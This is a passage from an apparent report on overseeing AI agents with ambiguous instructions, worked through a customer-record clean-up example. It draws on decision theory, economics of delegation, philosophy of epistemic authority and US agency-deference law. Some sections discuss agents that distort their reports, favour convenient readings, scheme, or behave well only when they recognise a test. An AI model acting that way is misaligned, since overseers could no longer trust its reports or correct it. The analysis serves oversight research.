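A reviewer can also be more suspicious, which catches more mistakes but raises more false alarms. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, gives the standard rule from signal detection theory. The reviewer should object when the ratio of the evidence's likelihood under a wrong reading to its likelihood under a right one exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the odds that the reading is right, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm over the cost of a miss. For the archive it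 is 9 × 200/500, or 3.6. For the deletion it is 0.036, so the administrator should object unless the evidence favours the agent's reading by about 28 to 1. The administrator should therefore be much harder to satisfy about the deletion, even if the agent gives the same argument for both plans.

### When the agent's aims differ from the requester's

The calculation so far covers only accidental misreadings. We need a different model for an agent that favours convenient readings. Economists have studied the similar problem of when a manager should leave a decision to a subordinate who is better informed but wants something slightly different, and they have done so for decades.

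Suppose the right share of the old records to archive is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows the right share and the overseer does not. The loss is the square of the difference between the share archived and the right share. The agent always prefers to archive a share that is larger by b than the overseer would want, perhaps because its training rewarded bigger clean-ups. Foerster and Habermacher (2025) work through this standard case in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*.

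If the overseer delegates, the result is always wrong by b, so the loss is b². If the overseer decides without the agent, the best choice is to archive half the records, which gives an average squared error of 1/12. Delegating is therefore better when b is below the square root of 1/12, or about 0.29. For example, an overseer who knows nothing about the right share to archive should delegate even if the agent will archive too many by a quarter of all the records.

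That tolerance exists only because the overseer doesn't know the right share. An employee who already knew it to within 0.1 would do better to decide alone if b exceeded about 0.06.

The overseer could also listen to the agent and then decide, but the agent may distort its report if its preferences differ from the overseer's. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), if the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would inflate them by b, the gap between the figures the two sides prefer. The overseer would learn to subtract b, and the agent would add more. In equilibrium the agent reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges get coarser as the two sides' preferences diverge.

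With b = 0.1, the agent can credibly say only whether the right share is below or above 30%. The overseer then archives 15% or 65%, the middle of each range. The dividing line is 30% because when that is the right share, the agent wants 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%. The average loss is about 0.031 if the overseer listens to the agent, 0.01 if the overseer delegates, and 0.083 if the overseer decides without the agent's information.

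Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that this holds more widely. A principal does better by delegating to an informed agent than by hearing the agent's report and then deciding, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Deciding from the report avoids the agent's bias but loses so much detail that the decision is usually worse. Foerster and Habermacher note that in the example with equally likely shares, delegation is better whenever the agent's report carries any information. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme, which is some evidence against relying on approval prompts.

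The model does not apply directly to AI agents, partly because it assumes that the overseer cannot check what the agent says. In practice, an overseer can easily run a query to verify an agent's claim that 400 accounts have placed no orders since 2019, and being able to check makes listening much more useful than the model suggests. The model also assumes that the agent knows the right answer. If the agent makes errors, their average squared size has to be added to b², and Foerster and Habermacher cite work in which listening can then beat delegating. Listening can also beat delegating when an expert chooses what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* shows that an expert with the power to decide learns only about the action they prefer, while an expert who has to persuade someone else may gather information that is equally useful to both.

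The most doubtful assumption is that the bias is constant and known. An agent that archives exactly the right share three times out of four, and archives everything the rest of the time, has an average loss of 1/12, the same as an overseer who knows nothing. An employee who checked only a few of the days when it archived the right share would think it was excellent.

### Authority on paper and in practice

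Keeping the right to approve may not give an overseer much control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal who hasn't learned about the options does best to approve whatever the agent proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. The agent then has real authority even though the principal can overrule it. Principals with too much to supervise lose control this way and approve many poor projects.

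Their model also gives the value of becoming informed. Let B be the value of the best project, e the chance that the agent knows the options, and α the share of B that the agent's favourite project delivers on average. An uninformed principal gets αeB and an informed one gets B, so learning enough to decide is worth (1 − αe)B. If e and α are both 0.9, that is 19% of B, which might justify ten minutes' reading for a small archive or a day of the administrator's time for the main customer database.

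Aghion and Tirole also describe what they call contingent delegation, an arrangement between full delegation and prior approval. The agent goes ahead without asking, and the principal can stop or reverse the work afterwards, but will do so only if the mistake does more harm than the reversal would. This suits the archive well, because the employee can let the agent proceed and restore accounts if someone complains, but it is useless for permanent deletions.

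The paper also found that close supervision has a drawback, because a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into finding good projects. It is unclear whether anything similar happens with AI agents, and the possibility seems a weak reason to supervise them less.

### How well anyone can estimate *p*

Employees rarely know the probability p that an agent's reading is right. This matters little for the archive, where accepting remains the best option until p falls below about 65%. An employee who thinks p is 90% can be far off and still be right to accept. For the deletion, accepting is better than asking only if p is above 99.4%.

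Establishing a figure like that takes a lot of evidence. Peh and colleagues calculate what a run of trials without a failure can show. With 95% confidence, five such trials show only that the failure rate is below 45%, 29 show that it is below 10%, and 59 show that it is below 5%. By the same formula, an overseer would need about 500 correct readings in a row before accepting a deletion on the agent's record alone.

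Those readings would also have to come from the same agent doing similar work. Peh and colleagues found that adding six facts to a task cut the rate of one AI mistake from nine runs in ten to four in ten, even though the facts made no difference to what a person had to do. They recommend re-estimating the rate whenever the model changes.

Asking the agent how confident it is would be quicker. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), using three models from late 2025 on 100 difficult coding tasks. After a model wrote a solution, a second copy of the model inspected the solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

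| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

If a model always overstated its chances of success by the same amount, an overseer could correct for it. The researchers made this correction for GPT-5.2-Codex and nearly eliminated the average gap between its confidence and its success rate. But an overseer using the corrected estimates would learn that about a third of solutions work, but would learn little about which ones. When a successful solution was paired with a failed one, the model's estimate was higher for the successful one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

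Seeing the finished work may even have made the estimates less useful. All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before any code existed, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand and correctly identified the main risk. After reading a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. A neat written plan for the customer records might reassure an employee in the same way.

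Telling the second copy to look for bugs reduced the share of failed solutions that it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, at roughly twice the cost. In one task where a one-line fix failed, a reviewer that was asked whether the fix was correct rated it at 85%. A reviewer that was asked to find problems rated it at 25%, after finding that a later function would drop the new field. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the new instruction lowered confidence by about the same amount for good and bad solutions, so it helped no more than a simple correction would have.

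*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search systematically makes agents overconfident, probably because searches return noisy evidence. An agent that looks up what "clean up" means in database work could become surer of its reading without being more likely to be right.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained small agents in text-based environments by rewarding them for stating a confidence that matched how the task turned out. The agents got better at recognising early on which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A company could use that confidence to decide that migrations need more review than address changes, but the employee couldn't use it to judge whether this week's migration plan is a bad one.

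All these studies measured confidence in completing a task, not confidence in having understood it. An agent may be rightly certain that it can delete every inactive account, even though the manager wanted them archived. An overseer who wants to know p should at least ask the agent how likely its reading is compared with the alternatives, though there is little evidence yet on how well agents answer that question.

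### Rare losses and repeated ones

A single figure for L can hide a wide range of costs. Suppose 98% of mistaken deletions cost $1,000, because a backup exists, and the other 2% destroy records that the company must keep by law and cost $2.45 million. The average is still about $50,000, but nearly all of it comes from the rare case. If one reading in ten is wrong, the rare case happens about once in 500 deletions. A company could easily make 100 deletions without encountering it and conclude that mistakes cost about $1,000. It would then start accepting deletions that it should have asked about. A cautious overseer should also give extra weight to losses that would bankrupt the company, because expected cost counts them only by their dollar amount.

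A higher risk of disaster can be a reason to let the expert decide. In *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, Deimen and Szalay (2024) model a decision-maker who bears the cost of departing from a plan and an expert who only wants the right response. They find that delegating becomes more attractive, relative to listening, as extreme conditions become more likely, because the decision-maker responds too little to the expert's warnings. They illustrate this with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout, before which BP used 6 centralizers in the well instead of the 16 that experts had suggested.

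In this model the expert is never wrong, but the decision-maker has distorted incentives. If an agent warns that Friday's migration will corrupt the accounts and the manager wants to keep to the date, the employee is in much the same position as BP. An agent that proposes to delete everything before Friday presents the opposite danger, so the overseer should keep the decision.

A large total expected loss doesn't by itself justify review. Accepting two hundred unrelated archives, at an expected loss of $50 each, comes to $10,000, but reviewing them all would cost $25,800. Review is easier to justify when the agent applies one reading repeatedly. If it has misunderstood "old", it will archive the wrong accounts in every batch, and a single check could prevent all of those mistakes. With the same figures as before and a separate $500 loss for each batch, from the fourth batch onwards one review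 costs less than accepting. From the tenth, the employee should ask the manager what "old" means.

Losses can also grow faster than the number of mistakes. Restoring one account is routine, but restoring thousands during a migration may not be. An agent might split a large job into a hundred steps that each look too small to check. The overseer should use the loss from the whole job in the formula, even if the approval prompts arrive one step at a time.

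### Spending limited attention

The formula treats d as fixed, but reviewers get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, labelled 125 actions by coding agents, many deliberately hard to judge, and scored an automatic filter that decided which ones to send to a person. The filter lost 50 points for letting through an action that should have been blocked and 1 point for stopping a safe one. With those penalties, the best policy was to send the reviewer almost everything.

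Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews and becomes two percentage points less reliable with each one after that, down to a minimum of 20%. When the filter sent every action for review, 57% of dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of actions. Turan states that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and that no real people took part. It is plausible that sending fewer actions for review can let fewer dangerous ones through, but these numbers are not a sound basis for setting a company's review rate.

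If attention does run out like this, r should include the harm from making later reviews less careful. If an employee sends the administrator twenty harmless archives in the morning, the administrator may check the deletion less carefully in the afternoon.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting each reviewer's load. Above the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Automated rules can handle reversible, low-risk actions, while people keep the irreversible and unfamiliar ones. The paper also suggests adding known mistakes to the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. This gives a direct estimate of d under normal working conditions, which is much better than assuming it is 60%.

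The remaining reviews should go to the cases where they help most. Shah and colleagues let reviewers see between 5% and 50% of the X-ray cases and compared ways of choosing them. When radiologists could often change the decision, choosing cases by the expected gain from a changed decision worked better than choosing by the model's uncertainty or by how much the radiologist was likely to add to the prediction. When radiologists could rarely change the decision, this method did no better than choosing the cases closest to the threshold for action.

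An overseer who doesn't know in advance where an AI system is unreliable can learn this while checking its work. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that moves human checks towards the tasks where the first checks show AI predictions to be poor. The method matched the accuracy of spreading checks evenly with up to 22.7% fewer human labels in one comparison and 4.5% fewer in another.

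Timing also matters within a single long task. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) proposes a model in which an agent drifts further from what the person wants with every stage since the last review, and later reviews take more effort because there is more work to inspect. In this model, the best schedule starts with reviews close together and never shortens the gap between them. This fits Gulati and colleagues' finding that information about a task's goal is most useful near the start. For the customer records, this schedule suggests checking the agent's definition of "old" before the agent changes anything, looking at the first small batch soon afterwards, and then waiting longer between reviews. A permanent deletion late in the job would still need its own check, because the model assumes that the agent can revise earlier work after a review.

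## How much weight a better-informed judgement deserves

An employee who reads "clean up the old customer records" will usually form an opinion about what it means before seeing the AI agent's plan. Suppose the employee assumes the manager wants the records archived, but the agent proposes deleting them permanently. The agent knows more about databases and has read every file in the project. The employee has to decide whether their own opinion should still be given any weight.

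Philosophers study this as a problem about *epistemic authorities*, people who are in a much better position than you to know the truth about some subject. They disagree about what you should do with your own reasons once you learn what the authority thinks.

### Replacing your own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the idea of *preemption* to explain authority over action. Two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator have agreed to act on the ruling. If one of them weighs the ruling against their original arguments and then ignores it, they have missed the point of arbitration. Raz held that people should accept an authority when following it, rather than their own judgement, makes them better at doing what they have good reason to do.

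Linda Zagzebski applied Raz's account of authority to belief in 2012. She holds that an authority's belief replaces all your other reasons for and against believing the same thing. This goes further than Raz, who excluded only the reasons that conflict with an order, so that someone can refrain from killing both because it is illegal and because it is wrong. On Zagzebski's view, an employee who already had good evidence that the manager wanted a deletion should set that evidence aside on learning that the agent reads the instruction the same way. Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that her view is especially hard to accept in cases like this, where the person and the authority already agree.

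The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Lange explains in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) that if an authority is reliably right more often than you are, you are most likely to be right if you adopt its answer, and that weighing its answer against your own evidence risks making you less accurate.

Suppose the agent and the employee each choose between two readings of an instruction, archive and delete, that are equally likely at the outset. Whichever reading is correct, the agent picks it 90% of the time and the employee 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 such instructions, they will both be right about 54 times and both wrong about 4 times. They will disagree about 42 times, and the agent will be right in about 36 of those, or 86%.

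An employee who always follows the agent will be right 90 times, while one who sticks to their own reading in a random half of the disagreements will be right only 75 times. Having what seems an especially good reason to disagree doesn't help much, because the employee's 60% record already includes the times they had such reasons. They would need some evidence that they have been right more often in those cases.

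The argument's weak point is that a track record is an average. The agent's 90% might come from being right on 98% of routine instructions, which make up four-fifths of the total, and on only 58% of unusual ones. If the employee is still right 60% of the time on the unusual ones, the agent will be right in only about 48% of disagreements over them. An employee who can recognise an unusual instruction should therefore slightly favour their own reading of it, despite the agent's much better overall record. But people may decide a case is unusual because they dislike the agent's reading.

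For preemption to apply, the employee also first needs evidence that the agent is the better judge, and sounding knowledgeable isn't enough. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses the tension between using evidence to identify an authority and then believing the authority without using evidence. Evidence of the agent's judgement is hard to collect for unclear instructions, because somebody has to find out each time what the requester meant.

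Evidence that an agent is reliable also has to cover what it reports. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemption, and Normative Power*, McMyler notes that Zagzebski's first cases involve trusting how another person forms a belief rather than what that person tells you. The difference matters when an agent favours convenient readings. If the analysis in its log supports archiving but it recommends deletion in its report, a good record of analysis is no reason to accept the report.

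Some philosophers argue for preemption from the nature of trust. They suggest that if trusting someone means making yourself vulnerable to them, it may also mean giving up your own reasons, even as a backup. Jäger's *The Trust Argument for Preemptionism* concludes that this argument fails. Even if it worked, it would suit oversight poorly, because much of an overseer's job is to serve as a backup.

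### Counting both judgements

Lange names Jennifer Lackey, Christoph Jäger and Katherine Dormandy among the philosophers who prefer a *total-evidence view*. They think you should treat an authority's verdict as a strong reason and weigh it together with your own reasons.

With the numbers above, the employee should choose the agent's reading under both views, but how confident they should be differs. Under preemption, the chance that the agent is right stays at 90% whatever the employee thinks. Under the total-evidence view, it rises to 93% if the employee agrees with the agent and falls to 86% if they disagree.

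That difference can affect whether the employee should pay for a review. With the costs given earlier for the customer records, a review was worth paying for once the possible loss exceeded about $1,800. That threshold drops to about $1,270 if the employee disagrees with the agent and rises to about $2,640 if they agree. The employee's opinion is therefore useful even though it never changes which reading is more likely.

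Constantin and Grundmann offer a good reply in defence of preemption in *Epistemic Authority*. They argue that an authority's belief gives you reason to think that someone has already evaluated your evidence, and has done it better than you could. Philosophers call this an *undercutting defeater*, a reason to stop relying on a piece of evidence. For example, if a colleague tells you that the widgets in front of you are under a red light, their looking red is no longer a reason to believe that they are red.

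The calculation depends on the two judgements being independent, and according to this reply they are not. Suppose the employee's only evidence is the wording of the migration ticket, which the agent has also read and interpreted more skilfully. The employee's opinion may then add nothing to the agent's, in which case the agent is right 90% of the time whether or not the employee agrees, as preemption implies. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz argue in *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption* that a formal version of the defence fails once one adds reasonable assumptions about reliability.

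How much weight an overseer should give an agent's judgement depends heavily on whether the agent has seen what the overseer has seen and made good use of it. An agent that has read every file will usually have more of the technical evidence, but it won't have heard the manager mention in the corridor that the sales team would be phoning lapsed customers in January.

Lackey objects that if you have set aside all your own reasons, it is hard to see on what grounds you could reject an authority's absurd advice. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you should obviously refuse. Grundmann replies in *Preemptive Authority* that an expert's judgement displaces only reasons that belong to the expert's field. You would still have a reason to refuse, because you don't need medical knowledge to see that nobody can swallow more than a pill a second, day and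 night.

Grundmann also argues that a judgement can seem absurd and still be right. Adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would leave a gap of 1.9 metres between the rope and the ground, though people tend to guess that the gap would be close to zero. A proposal to delete the entire customer table may seem just as absurd to an employee who doesn't know that the table is a spare copy. The employee's alarm is a good reason to ask whether another copy exists, but only weak evidence that the agent is wrong. What the manager said about January is stronger evidence, and the agent's skill with databases, however great, doesn't displace it. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a similarly limited form of preemption, in which laypeople may rationally disagree with an authority only in a narrow range of cases.

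### An expert on databases, not on the manager

Grundmann defines expertise relative to a person, a subject and a method. An astrophysicist can predict a comet's return much better than you can, but is no better at looking up and seeing whether it has arrived. An agent can likewise be an expert on cleaning up a database but not on what a particular manager wants.

If the manager is the overseer, the question of purpose is about what the manager meant, and people are usually right about what they meant. Say the manager is right 95% of the time, since managers sometimes forget what they meant or never had a clear intention, and the agent is still right 90% of the time. They will now disagree in about 14 cases out of 100, and the agent will be right in only 4.5 of those, or 32%, because this overseer is more accurate.

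| Question | Agent right | Overseer right | Agent right if they disagree | Agent right if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, employee overseeing | 90% | 60% | 86% | 93% |
| What the manager wanted, employee overseeing | 70% | 70% | 50% | 84% |
| What the manager wanted, manager overseeing | 90% | 95% | 32% | 99% |

The middle row covers an instruction that gives little information about its purpose, so the agent and the employee are both guessing. If they disagree, their readings are equally likely to be right, so neither should defer to the other, and it makes sense to ask the manager.

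Even the manager shouldn't dismiss the agent's reading entirely. An agent that is right in almost a third of such disagreements may have found something the manager forgot, such as a legal duty to erase the accounts.

In general, if the agent is right with probability *a* and the overseer with probability *h*, the odds that the agent is right when they disagree are a/(1 − a) × (1 − h)/h. In the first row that is 9 × 2/3, or 6 to 1. If the two readings weren't equally likely to begin with, the overseer should also multiply by the starting odds of the agent's reading. For example, if four out of five earlier clean-up requests at the company meant an archive, the odds for deletion start at 1 to 4. When the agent proposes deletion and the employee favours an archive, the odds that the agent is right are only 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

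When a task has more than two possible readings, the agent and the employee can disagree and both be wrong about what the manager meant. If merging duplicates is a third, equally likely reading and wrong answers are split evenly, the agent in the first row is right in 82% of disagreements, the employee in 14%, and neither in 5%.

This calculation doesn't apply to permission, because somebody has to grant it. If the finance director must approve a deletion, that approval is still needed even when there is a 99% chance the director would agree.

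### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange asks whether people should treat accurate AI systems as preemptive authorities. He thinks the case looks especially strong because some systems are more accurate than human experts, don't get tired and improve faster. But he argues that the usual objections are also stronger.

Any expert can miss a reason that a layperson knows. Lange expects this to be worse with AI, because users who see a system's strong record but can't follow its reasoning will assume it has already taken their own reasons into account. This is plausible, since an employee who has watched an agent correctly infer several unstated details has little cause to suspect that it lacks information about the January phone calls.

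Lackey has also objected that preemption can trap people in communities that have taught them to trust the wrong authorities. Lange thinks AI systems could do this less visibly, since they influence what people read and believe. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that language models now curate the information people receive, often in place of a search engine. If an employee knows the company's data policy only from the agent's summary, they will judge the agent's plan by a standard the agent supplied.

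Lange adds that AI systems lack the signs people use to spot an unreliable expert, such as hesitation and reasoning that others can inspect. That claim is too strong for current agents, which often write out their reasoning and will state how confident they are if asked. However, the coding models that Kaddour and colleagues tested were only slightly more confident in their good solutions than in their bad ones, so these signs may not help an overseer much.

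His remaining worry is that people would give up their own reasons and get nothing in return. A doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan it depends on has no basis for it except that the system produced it. This problem seems less serious for readings of instructions, because an agent can usually point to the file or sentence behind its reading, and the employee can check it.

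Lange's own proposal is a total-evidence view with a rule attached. Users should defer by default to a system with an established advantage, but withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

- The question falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated. Tests on database migrations don't cover what this manager wants.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a tendency to choose whichever reading lets the agent finish.
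- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees. If the database administrator says that deleting the accounts will break the invoices, the employee shouldn't simply side with the agent.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

The last condition can outweigh a very good record. Suppose a manager who wants to keep the records is 20 times as likely to make the remark about phoning lapsed customers as one who wants them deleted. If an agent that is right 90% of the time proposes deletion, the odds that it is right are 9 to 1 before taking the remark into account and 9 to 20 afterwards, which is a 31% chance.

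An employee can often find out whether the agent considered something by checking the log to see which files it opened. This is harder with a human expert. Lange also suggests giving the agent the reason it missed and asking it to reassess.

The rule is closer to preemption than Lange's description suggests. If none of the conditions holds, the user defers, so an employee who has only a hunch and no evidence beyond what the agent has seen does what Zagzebski would recommend. Defenders of preemption can also accept the fourth condition, because their argument assumes that the authority has already evaluated your evidence. The remaining dispute is mostly about how confident to be and whether to keep forming your own opinion. Lange thinks people should keep doing so, partly because experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong.

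For ambiguous tasks, the condition about domains probably matters most, because a company is much more likely to have tested an agent's technical work than its understanding of what each manager wants. Lange said in 2025 that few systems would easily meet his standard for an authority, which requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks on reliability, and a way for users to notice when a condition applies. Models have since become more capable and accurate, but the other two requirements depend largely on the companies that build and use the systems.

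### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Some philosophers say that an authority must have beliefs and be able to give reasons for them, which might rule out AI systems. Rico Hauswald, writing about what he calls *artificial epistemic authorities*, defends a functional account. As Lange presents it, authority depends on whether the source is in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, and an AI system could be. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises Hauswald for revising the concept of authority to fit AI, and prefers to model AI systems as sources of testimony.

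In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Mizrahi (2025) argues that language models can't be authorities because nobody can hold them accountable. Hauswald replied in the online journal Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, asking in his title why there shouldn't be reliable "bullshit machines". He has a point, since nobody can hold a thermometer accountable either and it is still sensible to believe one, and accountability makes no difference to the 86% figure.

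*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's outputs can justify belief or action only where people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strict for belief but reasonable for action. If the deletion was a mistake, the employee will have to explain why they approved it, and "the agent is usually right" may not satisfy the customers. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) also rejects the idea that accuracy alone makes an AI system an expert, and assigns authority to the person and the system working together.

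### When people can no longer check the work

Lange's rule works only if people can find out how reliable a system is. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research in February 2026, Ryan Greenblatt considers what happens when they can't. He argues that as AI systems get more capable, avoiding deference to them will become uncompetitive and then infeasible for more and more decisions, because people are too slow. He also expects *control*, meaning safeguards that would hold even if an AI system tried to defeat them, to eventually stop working.

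Greenblatt uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing the risks from AI and making strategic decisions, which goes much further than accepting one reading of a task. He expects people to defer on particular tasks well before that, while keeping control of other tasks or doing them themselves. An employee who lets the agent decide how to restructure the tables, but not which customers to keep, is doing this on a small scale.

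Greenblatt sets demanding conditions for full deference. The systems must not be *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other goals. They must remain *corrigible*, so that people can still correct them, and people must keep control of long-run decisions about values. They must also do good work on confusing problems where nobody can easily check the result, with judgement about as good as the best human experts'. Greenblatt would defer to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because he expects more capable ones to be harder to oversee and more likely to scheme.

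The AI systems would not have to be perfect at the start. Greenblatt hopes that good enough systems would make their successors better aligned and wiser. He guesses that, after a good start and with about a month's lead, they would have perhaps a 90% chance or better of managing the risks. He is fairly confident that something like this process is real, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it would be to start.

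One objection is that this argument mainly explains why people will be under pressure to defer, and pressure doesn't make the systems more reliable. Greenblatt largely accepts this. He says that deferring in a rush would carry huge risks and that more time for safety work would be much better. He thinks deferring may still be the best option if there is no time, though he doesn't argue for that claim.

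A more serious difficulty is that the track-record argument depends on scoring past answers, which nobody can do reliably for these tasks. Greenblatt proposes testing how systems behave on work that people can check, then establishing that the results carry over to work they can't. That fails if a system behaves well only because it recognises a test, or if someone has tampered with its training. For most of the discussion, he assumes that other people have dealt with those problems, including scheming, which he calls a large part of the difficulty. The conclusion is therefore much weaker than "we should defer to capable AI systems".

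The standard of the best human experts is also less definite than it sounds, because those experts disagree strongly about what to do. Greenblatt guesses that their level of judgement would still be enough, perhaps if several ways of reasoning were combined. But combining them won't remove a bias they all share.

It will also be difficult to keep decisions about values with people while AI systems handle strategy. How much risk to accept to go faster is a strategic choice, but it depends on what people want, as does the choice between archiving and deleting. "Manage the risks from AI" is a far vaguer instruction than "clean up the old customer records", and the systems carrying it out would have to settle many questions about its purpose. Greenblatt notes that they could always ask people for advice, but asking might eventually be too slow.

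## What courts' deference to agencies offers as a model

Courts in the United States have argued for more than a century about when to accept an expert's reading of an unclear instruction. The instructions are laws, which Congress often writes in broad terms and leaves to government agencies to carry out. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, which employs scientists and engineers, has to decide what the unclear parts of the Clean Air Act mean in order to administer it. If a company or campaign group sues over the agency's reading, a judge who may know very little about air pollution must decide whether to accept it.

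In the customer-records example, the manager corresponds to Congress, the AI agent to the agency, and the employee who approves the plan to the court. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws the general comparison. Agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that review them, but they may drift from their original purpose. People worry about the same combination in AI systems. However, Caputo is mainly interested in using AI systems to help govern AI, and the courts wrote their tests for government agencies, so the verdicts on the customer records below are extrapolations from the law.

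Suppose the agent plans to permanently delete every account with no orders in the past three years. It has read "clean up" as "delete" and "old" as "three years without an order". The employee thinks the manager probably wanted the accounts archived, and has no opinion about the three-year cutoff.

### Weighing the agency's view

The most flexible test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944). Seven packing plant employees claimed overtime for the several nights a week they had to stay in or near the company's fire hall. They could sleep, play pool or listen to the radio unless an alarm went off, which rarely happened. It was unclear whether the law counted this as working time. The official responsible for enforcing the law thought that time spent sleeping and eating should not count but the remaining hours should, because nothing suggested that the men would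 have chosen to spend them that way.

The Court held that judges did not have to follow the official's view but could use it for guidance, because it drew on wider experience than a judge gains from a single case. Its weight would depend on how thoroughly the official had considered the question, how sound the reasoning was, whether the view was consistent with earlier and later ones, and whatever else gave it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control".

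An employee using this test would look at how the agent reached its reading. The reading deserves more weight if the agent opened the retention policy and the notes from the last migration than if it went by the wording alone. It deserves less weight if the agent read the same phrase as "archive" in March and can't point to anything that has changed since. The employee would probably accept the three-year cutoff if the agent had checked how often lapsed customers come back. The agent would need a good argument for the deletion, and the employee could remain unconvinced.

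Thoroughness is a less reliable reason to defer to an AI agent than to an agency, because a language model can easily write a long and orderly justification for either reading. The number of relevant files the agent opened is a better measure than the number of pages it wrote. Length is a poor guide even with agencies. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes how changing one number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 public comments, and produced a 200-page introduction where the law requires a "concise general statement".

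### Accepting any reasonable reading

From 1984 to 2024, courts often had to defer to an agency's view rather than just weigh it. *Chevron Deference* (Barczewski, 2023), a primer written for Congress, explains the case that gave the doctrine its name. The Clean Air Act made certain states require permits for new or modified "stationary sources" of pollution. In 1981 the EPA let states treat a whole plant as one source, so a plant could add a polluting unit as long as its total emissions did not rise. An environmental group argued that each unit could be a source too.

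The Supreme Court upheld an EPA rule in *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the question and, if so, enforced that answer. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court had to accept the agency's reading as long as it was reasonable, even if the court would have read the law differently.

Barczewski identifies three reasons for deference in the decision. By leaving a gap, Congress had implicitly left the choice to the agency. The agency also knew more about the subject, and it answered to an elected president, so it was better placed than a court to settle a policy dispute. Deference also offered a way to decide confusing cases. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying during the deliberations, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

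Under this test the employee would have to approve the deletion. Archiving, merging and deleting are all reasonable meanings of "clean up", so it doesn't matter that the employee thinks archiving is more likely. With the costs used earlier, accepting the deletion loses $5,000 on average and asking the manager costs $300, but Chevron's two steps don't allow the employee to compare the two.

A court applying Chevron assumed that Congress had left a choice open and wanted the agency to make it. The court didn't need to believe that the agency was more likely to be right, whereas the philosophers' case for preemption depends on the expert being right more often. Some managers also leave choices open. If the message had said "archive whatever looks inactive to you", it would make little sense to ask whether the agent had found the correct definition of "inactive".

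The Court later limited which readings qualified. Under *United States v. Mead Corp.* (2001), the agency had to have adopted the reading using power Congress gave it to make rules with the force of law. Most readings that qualified came from a formal hearing or from a process in which the agency publishes a draft and considers the public's comments. Courts could still give other readings the weight they deserved under *Skidmore*.

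Following Mead, the employee would ask who authorized the agent to decide what words like "old" mean. A company might let agents propose record-keeping rules, circulate them to finance and sales, and have a data manager approve them. A three-year cutoff adopted that way would qualify for deference. A cutoff that the agent chose halfway through the task would not, and neither would the deletion, because access to the database doesn't give the agent authority to define which records are old.

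### When an agency reads its own rules

Agencies also have to interpret the rules they write. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, challenged the Department of Veterans Affairs. Howe reports that the department accepted that Kisor had post-traumatic stress disorder but refused to pay benefits going back to 1983, and that an appeals court deferred to the department's reading of its own regulation. The Supreme Court kept this kind of deference but told the appeals court to reconsider the case.

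Justice Elena Kagan's opinion sets several conditions for deference. According to Courthouse News Service, the rule must be "genuinely ambiguous" even after the court has used all the standard tools of interpretation, and the reading must be the agency's official position. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb adds that the reading must be reasonable and fall within the range of meanings the ambiguity leaves open. It must also draw on the agency's expertise and reflect a "fair and considered judgment" instead of a "convenient litigating position", according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq.

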